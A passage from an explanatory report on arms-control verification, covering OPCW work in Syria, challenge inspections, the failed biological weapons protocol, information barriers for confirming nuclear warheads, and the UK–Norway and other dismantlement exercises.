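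The OPCW instead sent its Fact-Finding Mission, created in 2014 to investigate reported attacks in Syria. Security problems kept the team out of Douma for almost a week after it arrived in Syria. It eventually concluded that the attack had involved a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, but it had no mandate to identify the attacker. In June 2018 the treaty's members gave the OPCW that task in Syria. By January 2026 its investigators had issued five reports, the latest of which attributed a 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita to a Syrian military helicopter. This route proved more useful for identifying attackers than a challenge inspection would have been, but it did not open the rest of Syria's programme to inspection.

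Much more came to light after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In March 2026 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, and that 19 of the 26 problems it had found in Syria's declarations were still unresolved. According to Reuters, inspectors and the new authorities have since found large quantities of undeclared weapons. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* mentions the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026. These findings justified the suspicions about Assad. But with so many possible sites, the success of a single challenge inspection would have depended heavily on choosing the right one.

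Evidence can also disappear when the host is cooperating. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to keep them in place, but inspectors could not visit safely until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. A challenge inspection would normally reach a site much faster, but it could not have made this one safe to visit.

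### Can an unused right deter?

Supporters of challenge inspections reply that the procedure may deter violations even if no one uses it. A government planning a secret nerve agent plant has to consider that inspectors might arrive at short notice. Even if they would probably miss the evidence, the risk of discovery might persuade the government to build a smaller plant or none at all.

The strength of this deterrent depends on how likely a request is, as well as how good the inspectors are. In the earlier example, inspectors who entered five of 20 buildings had a 25 percent chance of choosing the one with the evidence. If the government thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone will request an inspection, it would put the overall risk at 2.5 percent. Refusing access would have its own consequences, but every year without a request gives a potential cheat more reason to think that none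 will come. This is why participants in the Washington workshop wanted a first inspection, even if it found no conclusive evidence.

The lack of requests does not show whether the deterrent worked, because we would also expect no requests if governments had given up on the procedure. Better evidence would come from inside a weapons programme, such as minutes showing that officials cancelled a project, or moved it at great expense, because they feared an inspection. It would also be informative if a state suddenly corrected its declaration after another had threatened to request an inspection.

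Syria may provide some of this evidence. The OPCW collected about 6,000 documents there in 2025, received more than 50,000 pages from the Syrian authorities in January 2026, and has interviewed experts from the old programme. Assad's government kept undeclared weapons after joining the treaty in 2013, so the threat of inspection did not deter it from doing so. The records might still show whether that threat limited which weapons it kept or where.

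### The biological weapons protocol

Doubts about managed access helped defeat a similar plan for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations, with managed access to protect secrets. In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft.

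The United States objected that inspectors might learn secrets from drug companies and from laboratories that develop defences against biological attack, and would still be unlikely to catch a violator. The second objection was stronger in biology than in chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of a pathogen from a tiny sample, and the fermenters that make vaccines can also make weapons. A violator could sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrived and offer a plausible peaceful explanation for whatever remained.

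Supporters, including the European Union, answered that the host would keep control over sensitive areas, and that practice visits to drug plants and defence laboratories had shown that it could protect them. They thought declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to hide and give governments a way to pursue their suspicions, though they did not claim that inspectors would catch every violator.

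The reply about secrets was stronger because it rested on practice visits to real sites. The reply about cheating was harder to support, since those visits had mostly tested whether honest hosts could protect their secrets, and no challenge inspection had taken place in the four years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The negotiations ended without a protocol.

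## How can an instrument answer yes or no about a warhead without showing its data?

When inspectors have to confirm that a warhead is genuine, an information barrier can hide the instrument's readings from them. A shroud is no use for this because it hides the warhead itself.

The best-known early design came from the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that ran from 1996 to 2002. The IAEA was to check plutonium from nuclear weapons, some of it still in the shape of weapon parts. The three parties first looked for a measurement that could not pick up secrets. Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that every method they considered could reveal weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. The parties therefore decided to use ordinary instruments and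 block the inspectors' view of the readings.

### What the raw readings give away

A gamma-ray detector, like the American one on the *Slava*, can identify isotopes by the energies of their rays, which show up as peaks in a spectrum. The relative heights of the peaks show the proportions of the isotopes. They also depend on what lies between the plutonium and the detector, because most materials absorb low-energy rays more readily than high-energy ones. A 0.3-millimetre sheet of lead stops half the rays at 150 kiloelectronvolts (keV), but stopping half at 600 keV takes 5.2 millimetres (Göttsche and Kirchner, *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, 2014). An analyst with the full spectrum can therefore estimate how much material surrounds the plutonium and whether it is light or heavy.

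Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously and emits about 1,020 neutrons per gram per second, so the neutron count indicates its mass. The estimate is only rough because some neutrons cause further fissions and plutonium oxide produces extra neutrons. A neutron multiplicity counter corrects for both effects by recording how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes within a few dozen microseconds. These three rates are enough to calculate the spontaneous fission rate, the multiplication by further fissions and the contribution from oxide. The spontaneous fission rate gives the mass of plutonium-240, while the multiplication depends on how the metal is arranged, which is a design secret.

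The two measurements together give the total mass of plutonium. If the neutron counter measures 100 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma spectrum shows that this isotope makes up 5 percent of the plutonium, the object contains 2 kilograms of plutonium. A host would not want inspectors to see that figure.

### From the container to the light

The Trilateral Initiative's instrument was called the AVNG. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) gives its specifications. Before each session, the operators calibrate the gamma detector, measure the background radiation and test the neutron counter with a californium source. They then put the sealed container into a shielded enclosure that holds both detectors. The detectors run at the same time because the mass calculation needs both results and the designers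 wanted to keep secret data in memory as briefly as possible.

A shielded cable carries the signals to a locked metal cabinet. One simple computer inside analyses the gamma rays and another the neutrons. A third unit compares their results with the agreed thresholds and passes on only a yes or no for each. These answers leave the cabinet through a one-way link and appear on a display, which could be as simple as green or red lights. The metal shielding blocks radio signals that could carry secrets out of the cabinet or commands into it.

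The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are stored in read-only memory and the measurements in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate device called a security watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data.

The AVNG also has an open mode, in which inspectors can measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode is on, so it should work the same way when the object is classified. This gives inspectors a reason to trust the light, although the host might still have tampered with the equipment in a way these tests would miss.

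Hiding the data makes the instrument harder to repair. American laboratories built two prototypes, and both developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues report that the builders spent a long time looking for the causes. They suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with another one-way link to assure inspectors that the host was only reading from the machine.

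### Checking agreed properties

The AVNG used the attribute method, in which the two sides agree on properties that a genuine item must have and the instrument tests for each one. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the object had to contain plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, and the plutonium had to exceed a certain mass. Plutonium in spent fuel from power reactors contains more plutonium-240 than weapons-grade plutonium does, so the ratio distinguishes the two. In the example above, with 5 percent plutonium-240 and the rest plutonium-239, the ratio is about 0.05 and the object passes.

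Yan and Glaser review the other main systems in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An American system shown to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000 also tested for the plutonium's age, the absence of oxide (which indicates metal) and symmetry. A Chinese weapons institute completed a system that tested for the same six attributes in 2011. A later American design added uranium and high explosive. The device that Britain and Norway built tested only for the presence of plutonium and its isotopic ratio.

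A threshold lets the host prove that an object contains enough plutonium without declaring how much, but setting it is difficult. Göttsche and Kirchner mention that at least one project considered 500 grams. This would suit the United States, which has already declassified the fact that every American weapon core containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. But the test would be weak. The same declassification rules list 4 kilograms as hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive, and a host could remove seven-eighths of the plutonium from an object containing that much and still pass. Yan and Glaser give the AVNG's eventual threshold as 2 kilograms, which limits this kind of cheating more but also reveals more.

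Some instruments need a low mass threshold because they can greatly underestimate the plutonium in a weapon. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a portable system called TRADS that used only a gamma detector. It stood one metre from the weapon and counted for ten minutes, so the weapon did not have to fit inside a neutron counter. Plutonium absorbs much of its own gamma radiation, and 2.4 millimetres of the metal is enough to halve the rays at 600 keV. TRADS therefore calculated the smallest mass that could have produced the spectrum. Mitchell and Tolk (2000), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, report that this worked well for a thin plate containing 375 grams of plutonium-239, which the system estimated at about 330 grams. For a solid ball containing 2,230 grams, the estimate was 290 grams. If a host's weapons contained balls like this,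 the threshold would have to be below 290 grams or genuine weapons would fail.

Uranium is harder to measure than plutonium. The strongest gamma ray from uranium-235 has only 186 keV of energy, so a container or the weapon itself can easily absorb it. Uranium also emits far too few neutrons for passive counting, so an instrument has to fire neutrons at the object and measure the fissions they cause. The result depends on how those neutrons reach the uranium, which inspectors cannot know without design information. Göttsche and Kirchner judged in 2014 that reliable tests of uranium attributes were still at an early stage.

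### Comparing with a reference item

The template method is similar to the neutron benchmarks of the INF Treaty. The instrument checks whether an item's radiation matches a stored reference, without calculating the item's mass or composition. Since 1994, staff at Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, have used a Sandia system to confirm the identity of plutonium pits in this way. Sandia later added an information barrier and called the new version the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS).

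Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe how it works. The detector is a crystal of sodium iodide, which blurs together peaks that a germanium detector would separate. The processor sorts the gamma rays into 17 broad energy bands, subtracts the background and saves the result as the template. When inspectors want to check another item, the processor sorts its gamma rays into the same bands and calculates a statistic called the reduced chi-square. In its usual form this is:

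χ²ᵣ = (1/ν) Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here mᵢ is the new item's count in band i, tᵢ is the template's count, σᵢ is the difference expected from chance and ordinary variation between items, and ν is roughly the number of bands. If the new item differed from the template by twice the expected amount in every band, the result would be about 4. TRIS confirms a match when the result is below 4.

The answer depends heavily on how much variation the designers allow in each band. Slides by Seager (2007), *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, list allowances of 1 percent around the main plutonium-239 peaks and 20 percent around a peak from americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. Two bands do not count toward the answer.

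Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in a band and the new item has 10,400. Leaving the background aside, random counting errors contribute 20,400 to σ². A 1 percent allowance, which is 100 counts, adds 100² and raises σ² to 30,400. The band then adds 400²/30,400, or about 5.3, to the sum. With a 20 percent allowance, it adds only 0.04. A tolerant band prevents false alarms about old plutonium, but it also lets a fake item differ more from the template without being detected.

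The TRIS processor has two halves with a steel plate between them. The secret half handles the spectrum, and the other half runs a small keypad and screen. The two halves communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once secret data are present, only whole-number codes can pass, and each code stands for a command or a message written in advance. Sandia also replaced the backup battery in the unit that records the spectrum, so that the spectrum would vanish when the power went off.

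Someone must store the secret template between inspections. TRIS keeps it on a small memory chip with a digital signature that would expose any alteration. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the signature covers the whole template, so the host cannot show inspectors any part of it to build confidence. They propose storing the numbers on punched cards. The host could then lay a mask over the cards and reveal, for example, the total count in one band.

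### How each method can fail

| | Attributes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass means | The object has the agreed properties | The object resembles the reference item |
| Secret data stored between inspections | None | The template |
| What could pass wrongly | Weapons-grade plutonium that is not from a warhead | A fake, if the reference was also a fake |
| Most useful for | Different items with features in common | Many items of the same type |

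Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attribute systems. A lump of plutonium that was never in a weapon could pass the three Trilateral tests, but copying a particular warhead's whole radiation spectrum would take more work. This advantage disappears if the host supplied a fake reference item, which is known as the initialisation problem. Attribute systems need no reference warhead, and inspectors can test them with unclassified plutonium.

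A template can also fail to distinguish between different items. According to a 1997 US government study summarised by Anderson and colleagues, similar warheads, such as those of the Trident I and Trident II missiles, might be hard to tell apart. More penetrating methods may do better. An Oak Ridge system that can use an outside neutron source correctly identified 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test, but Yan and Glaser found no sign that anyone had combined it with an information barrier.

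The gamma rays that reach the detector come mostly from the outer few millimetres of the metal. A host could therefore put a layer of weapons-grade plutonium around poorer material, and the detector would measure the isotopic ratio of the layer. If the instrument used that ratio to convert the neutron count into a mass, the mass would be wrong too.

Containers can distort an instrument's readings even when the host is honest. In one of Göttsche and Kirchner's measurements, 2 millimetres of lead hid the plutonium peaks below 170 keV, which is why designers prefer a group of peaks near 640 keV. In their simulation of 2 kilograms of plutonium, a common storage container raised the neutron count by 33 percent, partly because its insulation slowed the neutrons and made them easier to detect. Inspectors unaware of this effect could accept an object that was too light, so an honest host has some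 reason to tell them what the container is made of.

### How ten answers can reveal a mass

One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but a series of them can reveal a great deal. Suppose an inspector knows that an object contains between zero and 10.24 kilograms of plutonium and can set the threshold freely. The inspector first asks whether the mass is above 5.12 kilograms. The next threshold is 7.68 kilograms if the answer is yes and 2.56 if it is no. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers divide it by 1,024 and locate the mass to within 10 grams.

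The host must therefore agree to the thresholds in advance and make sure nobody can change them during an inspection. The AVNG's specifications allow the operator only a few simple switches to select the type of measurement.

Even a fixed threshold can reveal the plutonium mass if inspectors repeat the measurement often enough. Every reading contains some random error, so if the true mass M is close to the threshold T, the answer will sometimes be yes and sometimes no. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the chance of a yes is Φ((M − T)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the threshold is 2 kilograms, σ is 50 grams and inspectors get 84 yeses in 100 measurements, they can infer that the mass is about 2.05 kilograms. The host can prevent this by limiting the number of measurements, or by choosing a threshold so far below the true mass that the answer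 is practically always yes. However, a threshold that low makes it easier to remove plutonium unnoticed.

Inspectors could get a similar result by moving the detector, since changing the distance alters the count much as changing the threshold would. The length of a measurement could also leak information if the instrument kept counting until it had enough data. TRADS avoided both problems by fixing the detector's distance and height and the counting time. With a template, the host also has to control which objects inspectors may present, because someone who could test a long series of specially made sources would gradually learn what the template contained.

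### How the Trilateral Initiative ended

In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea lists four levels of ambition for the initiative, from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The parties chose the second, at which the IAEA would accept plutonium in classified forms but would not try to establish that it came from a warhead. Checking the three attributes was enough for this. Confirming that an object was a particular model of warhead would have required templates and raised much greater security concerns.

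One reason to inspect plutonium in secret forms was that the two states could submit it much sooner if an information barrier protected it. Converting weapon parts into shapes that revealed nothing would be expensive and could take decades. The submitted plutonium would stay under inspection permanently, unlike the 12 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the United States had placed under IAEA safeguards in 1993 and could withdraw at any time. To decide how many containers to check, the parties assumed that losing about 1 percent of the stock could be strategically important.

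American experts demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. It combined several designs, from standard IAEA software on a desktop computer to a custom-built machine with very little software, so that the parties could compare them. The six-attribute system of August 2000 was formally a separate American project, although many of the same American and Russian experts took part.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed, separately from the Trilateral Initiative, to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium each. A different American team negotiated that agreement, and the IAEA heard about it only when the talks were nearly over. Shea thinks it took political attention away from the Initiative. In November 2001 the two governments were still close to settling a model inspection agreement, but neither the Bush nor the Putin administration supported the Initiative as its predecessor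 had. In 2002 they closed it and declared it a success.

The project's working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from making such inspections. This was optimistic, since the AVNG was unfinished and Shea had written a year earlier that authentication, the inspectors' assurance that the equipment worked as agreed, was still the IAEA's hardest task. Russian scientists completed the AVNG under a different agreement with the United States. In June 2009 they demonstrated it to a joint audience at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre. They ran it in both open and secure modes, using several kilograms of plutonium.

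It was never used at Mayak, the Russian storage site the parties had intended it for. Yan and Glaser report that Russia decided to convert plutonium into unclassified forms before storing it there. Inspectors could then have measured the plutonium without an information barrier, but they could not have confirmed that it came from warheads.

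## What did the UK–Norway dismantlement exercises find?

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study whether a state without nuclear weapons could itself check that a nuclear power was dismantling its warheads. If only nuclear powers did the checking, other governments would have to take their word for the result. Britain had offered at a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in 2005 to work with others on verification, and four Norwegian laboratories accepted. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper for the next conference, describes the project as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state to research this together. VERTIC, an independent research group, helped to start the project and observed it.

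The treaty's limits on sharing warhead secrets bound both partners, so the British could not show the Norwegians a real weapon. For the first exercises, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear power and host, and Britain played the non-nuclear state that sent inspectors. The swap let each side experience some of the other's problems, and it left the hosts with no real warhead secrets to reveal. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, instead of plutonium. The planners designed the imaginary weapons laboratory around features that any nuclear weapons complex might have.

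In the scenario, the Kingdom of Torland had decided to dismantle its last ten nuclear weapons, gravity bombs of a type called Odin. It invited the Republic of Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one of them. The job would be complete when the bomb's pit was in a monitored store.

### Agreeing on the terms

In December 2008 the British inspectors made a familiarisation visit to learn the site's layout and negotiate what they could do when they returned. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009) describes how the role play began at the inspectors' hotel, where Torland's transport collected them. After access training and presentations by the hosts, the two teams negotiated and then toured the site, from the explosives stores to the final repository.

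The inspectors wanted to trace the route the bomb's parts would take and find the points where someone could remove or swap them. The hosts escorted the inspectors closely and shrouded sensitive objects, but let them ask the staff some unscripted questions. In the negotiations, Torland's team agreed to many things only "in principle" and referred others to a higher authority.

The visit ended with an outline agreement on monitoring. VERTIC thought the two sides reached it largely because of the idea of an information barrier, although engineers were still building prototypes of the device five months later.

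### Dismantling the Odin bomb

The inspectors returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement, which took several days. They had an office in a low-security area, where they could use their own computers and discuss the day's plan with the hosts. Before entering the high-security area, they showed identification, handed over their phones and watches, and went through a metal-detector search. Inside, they wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read before the inspectors left.

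Torland supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area, and its staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors supervised. This prevented the inspectors from bringing in hidden sensors. It also gave Torland a chance to tamper with the instruments, as American technicians had done in 1967. The players assumed that both sides had checked the equipment beforehand.

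First, the teams swept the dismantlement area with hand-held gamma and neutron detectors to check that it held no hidden radioactive material, and sealed it. The hosts then brought in a closed container that they said held the bomb. The information barrier showed a green light if it detected the declared material. After each stage, the hosts presented the pit in a different sealed container, and the barrier checked it again. Ordinary detectors showed that the other containers held nothing radioactive before they left the building. Each night the pit went into a secured store, and at the end the teams swept the area again.

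To stop the hosts from swapping the seals, the inspectors applied adhesive mixed with glitter to each one. The specks settled in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. The inspectors photographed the pattern and later switched rapidly between that photograph and a new one on a screen, so that any difference would stand out.

All this was meant to show that the radioactive material was in one container and nowhere else. Showing that it was nowhere else was harder. Some shrouds covered tools that the technicians needed for the dismantlement, so those shrouds could not be sealed, and a shroud could have hidden a shielded container. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. Torland also had too few staff. At times the inspectors outnumbered them, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

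The cobalt-60 made the technical task easier because its main gamma rays, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV, pass through containers more readily than those used to identify plutonium. It also made the test less realistic because it emits no neutrons, so the neutron sweeps could not have found the stand-in if someone had diverted it.

The barrier gave a green light all four times. Luvania's inspectors reported with high confidence that the objects declared as the Odin bomb had moved through the dismantlement process as Torland had said. They could not confirm that the object had ever been an Odin bomb. A few of them had seen its outer casing, and Torland had provided redacted records with serial numbers and dates, but a host could forge both. This is another form of the initialisation problem, because seals and surveillance can show that nobody swapped an object after the inspection began, but not that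 it was genuine at the start.

Both teams felt highly confident despite what Norway and the United Kingdom call "obvious weaknesses" in the technology and procedures, and they identified several points at which Torland might have diverted material. The exercise produced no detection rates like those from Field Test 34, where the organisers had planted fakes, so it is hard to know how far the inspectors' confidence was justified.

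### A less cooperative host

Security had been light in Norway, so the planners held the next exercise, in December 2010, at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). Britain now played Torland and Norway played Luvania. They used a low-security building that had nothing to do with real dismantlement, and AWE's staff imitated the controls of a weapons plant. *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* reports that the planners told the hosts to put security first, volunteer little and act as if they had no experience of inspections. Several of the Norwegian inspectors had inspection experience, some of it with the OPCW.

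The exercise covered only a first visit to the building where an Odin bomb would arrive, so the inspectors saw a container but no dismantlement. They spent the first day negotiating.

| What Luvania wanted | Torland's answer |
|---|---|
| Plans of the buildings | No, because the layout was part of the site's security |
| Satellite positioning to confirm the location | No, not even for Torland's own staff |
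| Details of how the weapons would be transported | No |
| Details of how the container was built | No |
| Background radiation readings | Not yet; the two sides should discuss it in their joint technical work |
| Seals to take away and test | Yes, from a random sample |

Torland allowed two visits of up to 75 minutes, with four inspectors each. It cited rules on explosives and radiation for these limits, though it also found small groups easier to control. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes applied to the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, so the inspectors lost much of their time changing into protective clothing. Once inside, they had to stay on marked walkways and could not approach the walls.

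The two sides compromised only on the seals. The inspectors picked two sets at random from Torland's supply, then took one away and cut it apart to look for tampering. The hosts carried the other set in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors watched it. Torland's staff then applied those seals to the container, and one inspector checked them. If Torland had doctored many of the seals, the random choice would have given the inspectors a good chance of finding out. But both sides lost sight of the second set at times, and a dishonest host could have switched it then.

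The Norwegians left with a general idea of the building but could not say how it fitted into the rest of the dismantlement. They could not identify routes someone might use to remove material, or judge whether the host could fool a radiation detector there, and they had little confidence in their findings.

The UK-Norway Initiative took the contrast with 2009 as a sign that a cooperative host raises inspectors' confidence. That is plausible, but the planners had also changed the inspectors, the site and the task, and had deliberately made security as intrusive as possible. The exercise is better evidence that vague language and missing information do damage. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) concluded that only clear procedures, agreed in advance, could protect an inspection against a change in either side's behaviour.

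### The jointly built information barrier

During these exercises, engineers from both countries were developing the information barrier. They assumed from the start that each side would trust only a device it had helped to design. They also expected that a complicated device would be hard to check and that it would be difficult to convince politicians the device was sound, so they kept it simple.

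AWE built one prototype and two of the Norwegian laboratories built another to the same design. A germanium detector sent its signals to a battery-powered unit made from standard commercial parts. The unit recorded the gamma-ray energies and compared them with those expected from the declared material. It then showed a green light if enough of the material was present, or a red light if not, and deleted the readings. The host could replace any module at the inspectors' request and let them examine the original.

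The 2009 prototypes tested only for cobalt-60. By 2015 the device could detect plutonium and, like the AVNG, compare its isotopic ratio with an agreed threshold.

In autumn 2012 the team tried the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and had a range of isotopic ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised reference samples. The team used the results to estimate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail an item under laboratory conditions.

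These error rates matter more when inspectors have many containers to check. If a barrier wrongly fails a genuine item 2 percent of the time and inspectors check 50 genuine items, the chance of at least one red light is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand what a red light means. They could repeat the measurement, but the host would want to limit repeats to protect the secret value.

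In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom said that interpreting a result from an unknown object was an unsolved problem. The information barrier had no test for a minimum mass of plutonium, since that would require the host to declare something about the mass. The two governments stressed that the barrier was a research tool and would be difficult to use in real inspections.

The engineers also wrote the software twice to see which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but a separate program must translate for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions but harder to read. The project ended in 2016, when the team put the designs, code and performance data online.

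### How confidence forms

The exercises had ended in "high" and "low" confidence, but nobody had defined either term. In December 2011, Britain and Norway discussed the problem at a workshop with delegates from the United States and 12 non-nuclear states. *The UK - Norway Initiative*, the initiative's report on the workshop, says the delegates asked how much confidence was enough but did not settle on an answer. They also noted that a real inspection might be more hostile than the cooperative exercises.

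From 2013, the two countries worked with King's College London on exercises to study the question. The researchers distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a belief in the other side's good intentions. A government may have either without the other. For example, it may distrust a rival but have good instruments for detecting its violations.

Six student exercises had taken place in Norway by April 2015, with participants from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The organisers gave the students lectures, a detailed briefing and fixed rules for the inspection, so that confusion about the game would not distort the results. They controlled the technical information the students received and the human factors that might affect trust, and observed how these influenced the students' assessment of the inspection. They collected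 data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and feedback during play. King's College was still analysing the data when the two governments reported on the project.

The earlier exercises with professionals had suggested that inspectors became more confident when they could isolate the declared item and keep track of it, when they understood how the plant worked and when the host was helpful. Ambiguous or inconsistent information seemed to make them less confident. Inspectors who can isolate and track the item and who understand the plant have reason to believe that cheating would be hard to hide. Helpfulness is weaker evidence, because a host that was cheating would also have reason to be helpful. Norway and the United Kingdom warned that familiarity could lead inspectors to mistake trust in the host for confidence in the process.

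### Rehearsals with real fissile material

Britain was also running more realistic exercises with the United States. A 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, so a failed method would not cause a security breach. The British defence ministry and NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, described the first 15 years of this work in a joint report published in 2015.

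The early exercises showed how much inspectors depend on the people they meet. At Britain's Burghfield weapons plant in 2002, the hosts let selected staff answer the American visitors' questions freely. The staff gave away nothing sensitive, and the conversations helped convince the visitors that the plant was what the hosts said it was. At the American Pantex plant in 2006, the staff read from prepared answers. This was safer for the host, but at first the British visitors wondered whether they were talking to real plant workers. At Burghfield in 2008, the teams had no working information barrier, so a physicist from an American weapons laboratory did the barrier's work manually.

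The largest exercise began in July 2010 and ended with a monitoring visit to Burghfield in November 2011. It used a detailed mock-up of a nuclear device with real fissile material and simulated explosives. The researchers defined dismantlement as separating the fissile material from the high explosive. It is fairly easy to confirm that some fissile material is in the right container, but much harder to show that all of it is there. The most common approach is to check that none has gone anywhere else.

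The team built a "room within a room", a controlled boundary around the place where technicians took the device apart. It secured the boundary with tamper-indicating panels, seals and cameras, and used radiation portals to check for fissile material crossing it. These measures were more thorough than the sweeps and seals used in Norway, and the real material made the radiation checks more realistic, but the test still did not involve a real warhead. American and British scientists had measured real warheads and components since 2001, and NNSA reports that no single technique could confirm every property a host might declare.

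The U.S.-U.K. exercise also had a fictional treaty. According to Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016), written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, Britain played Avalonia, whose warhead was to be dismantled, and the United States played Tachonia, which monitored the work. The review found that the two teams argued over who should check the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes the relevant passages.

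The monitors regarded authentication as their responsibility alone and did not expect to explain why they wanted a particular test or rejected a particular instrument. The hosts expected an equal say, because a mistake in authentication could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The monitors saw the hosts' requests for reasons as interference, and when the monitors refused to give any, the hosts began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

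Both sides were acting reasonably. They were close allies that had worked together on verification for a decade, and their teams had spent well over a year preparing this exercise. Rivals would probably find it harder to recover from the same misunderstanding.

### Later exercises with more countries

In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States began planning a joint exercise as the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. They held it over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, describes how the participants used the base's old nuclear facilities, along with cases and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb, to practise monitoring the withdrawal of warheads from deployment. Such monitoring could become part of a treaty long before general disarmament. One senior Swedish participant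 said they had learned more in those two weeks than in any other two weeks of their life. But the partners had published no detailed report by 2019, so outsiders had little basis for judging how well the methods worked.

The United States initiated a larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which began work in 2015. The group first studied dismantlement in a walkthrough exercise. The participants concluded that multinational monitoring should be possible, although IPNDV acknowledged that "tough challenges remain".

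France and Germany then organised a practical exercise for the partnership, called NuDiVe, at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in September 2019. The Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise* says some 30 experts from 13 countries took part, while NTI, an American non-profit that sent a staff member, counted just over 20 participants from 11 countries. The participants tested inspection procedures and equipment on a mock warhead with a radioactive stand-in, under the safety and security rules of a fictional nuclear state.

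The second NuDiVe exercise, in April 2022, emphasised measurement technology more. The University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), published just before the exercise began, describes a plan involving seven inspectors and seven host representatives. The dummy contained radioactive barium and californium, which made it a better substitute than cobalt alone because californium, like plutonium, emits neutrons. The partnership also ran two measurement campaigns at the Belgian nuclear research centre, in 2019 and 2023. The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10*, a review of the partnership's first decade, credits this work with producing a toolkit of options for future inspections.

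Adding countries to an exercise tests whether people from different backgrounds can follow the same procedures, but it does not give non-nuclear inspectors any more access to a real warhead. Every participant still knows that the host has no weapon to hide.

### Research or diplomacy?

Plant, who helped present the UK–Norway barrier to other governments in 2016, questions how serious Britain was about this work. In 2007 the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted the country to become a "disarmament laboratory". That year the Labour government also asked parliament to support keeping nuclear weapons, and more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against it. Verification research let ministers show critics in their own party that they were also working for disarmament.

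Plant estimates that Britain spent £2–3 million a year on the research, while its nuclear weapons programme was due to cost more than £40 billion over ten years. Britain had reduced its own arsenal without inviting anyone to verify the cuts. Plant suspects that the government liked to talk about monitored dismantlement because nobody was likely to ask for it soon. The partners in the four-country project first promised a "model verification protocol" and later only "model verification strategies", and he takes this as evidence that the government was more cautious about real commitments.

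But Plant considers the purely political explanation "rather cynical" and incomplete. He thinks British ministers were genuinely torn about nuclear weapons. He also credits the UK–Norway work with changing attitudes. In 2007 it was difficult even to hold such discussions with a non-nuclear state, and both governments faced questions about whether they might break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A decade later, dozens of officials from non-nuclear states were routinely discussing the same problems.

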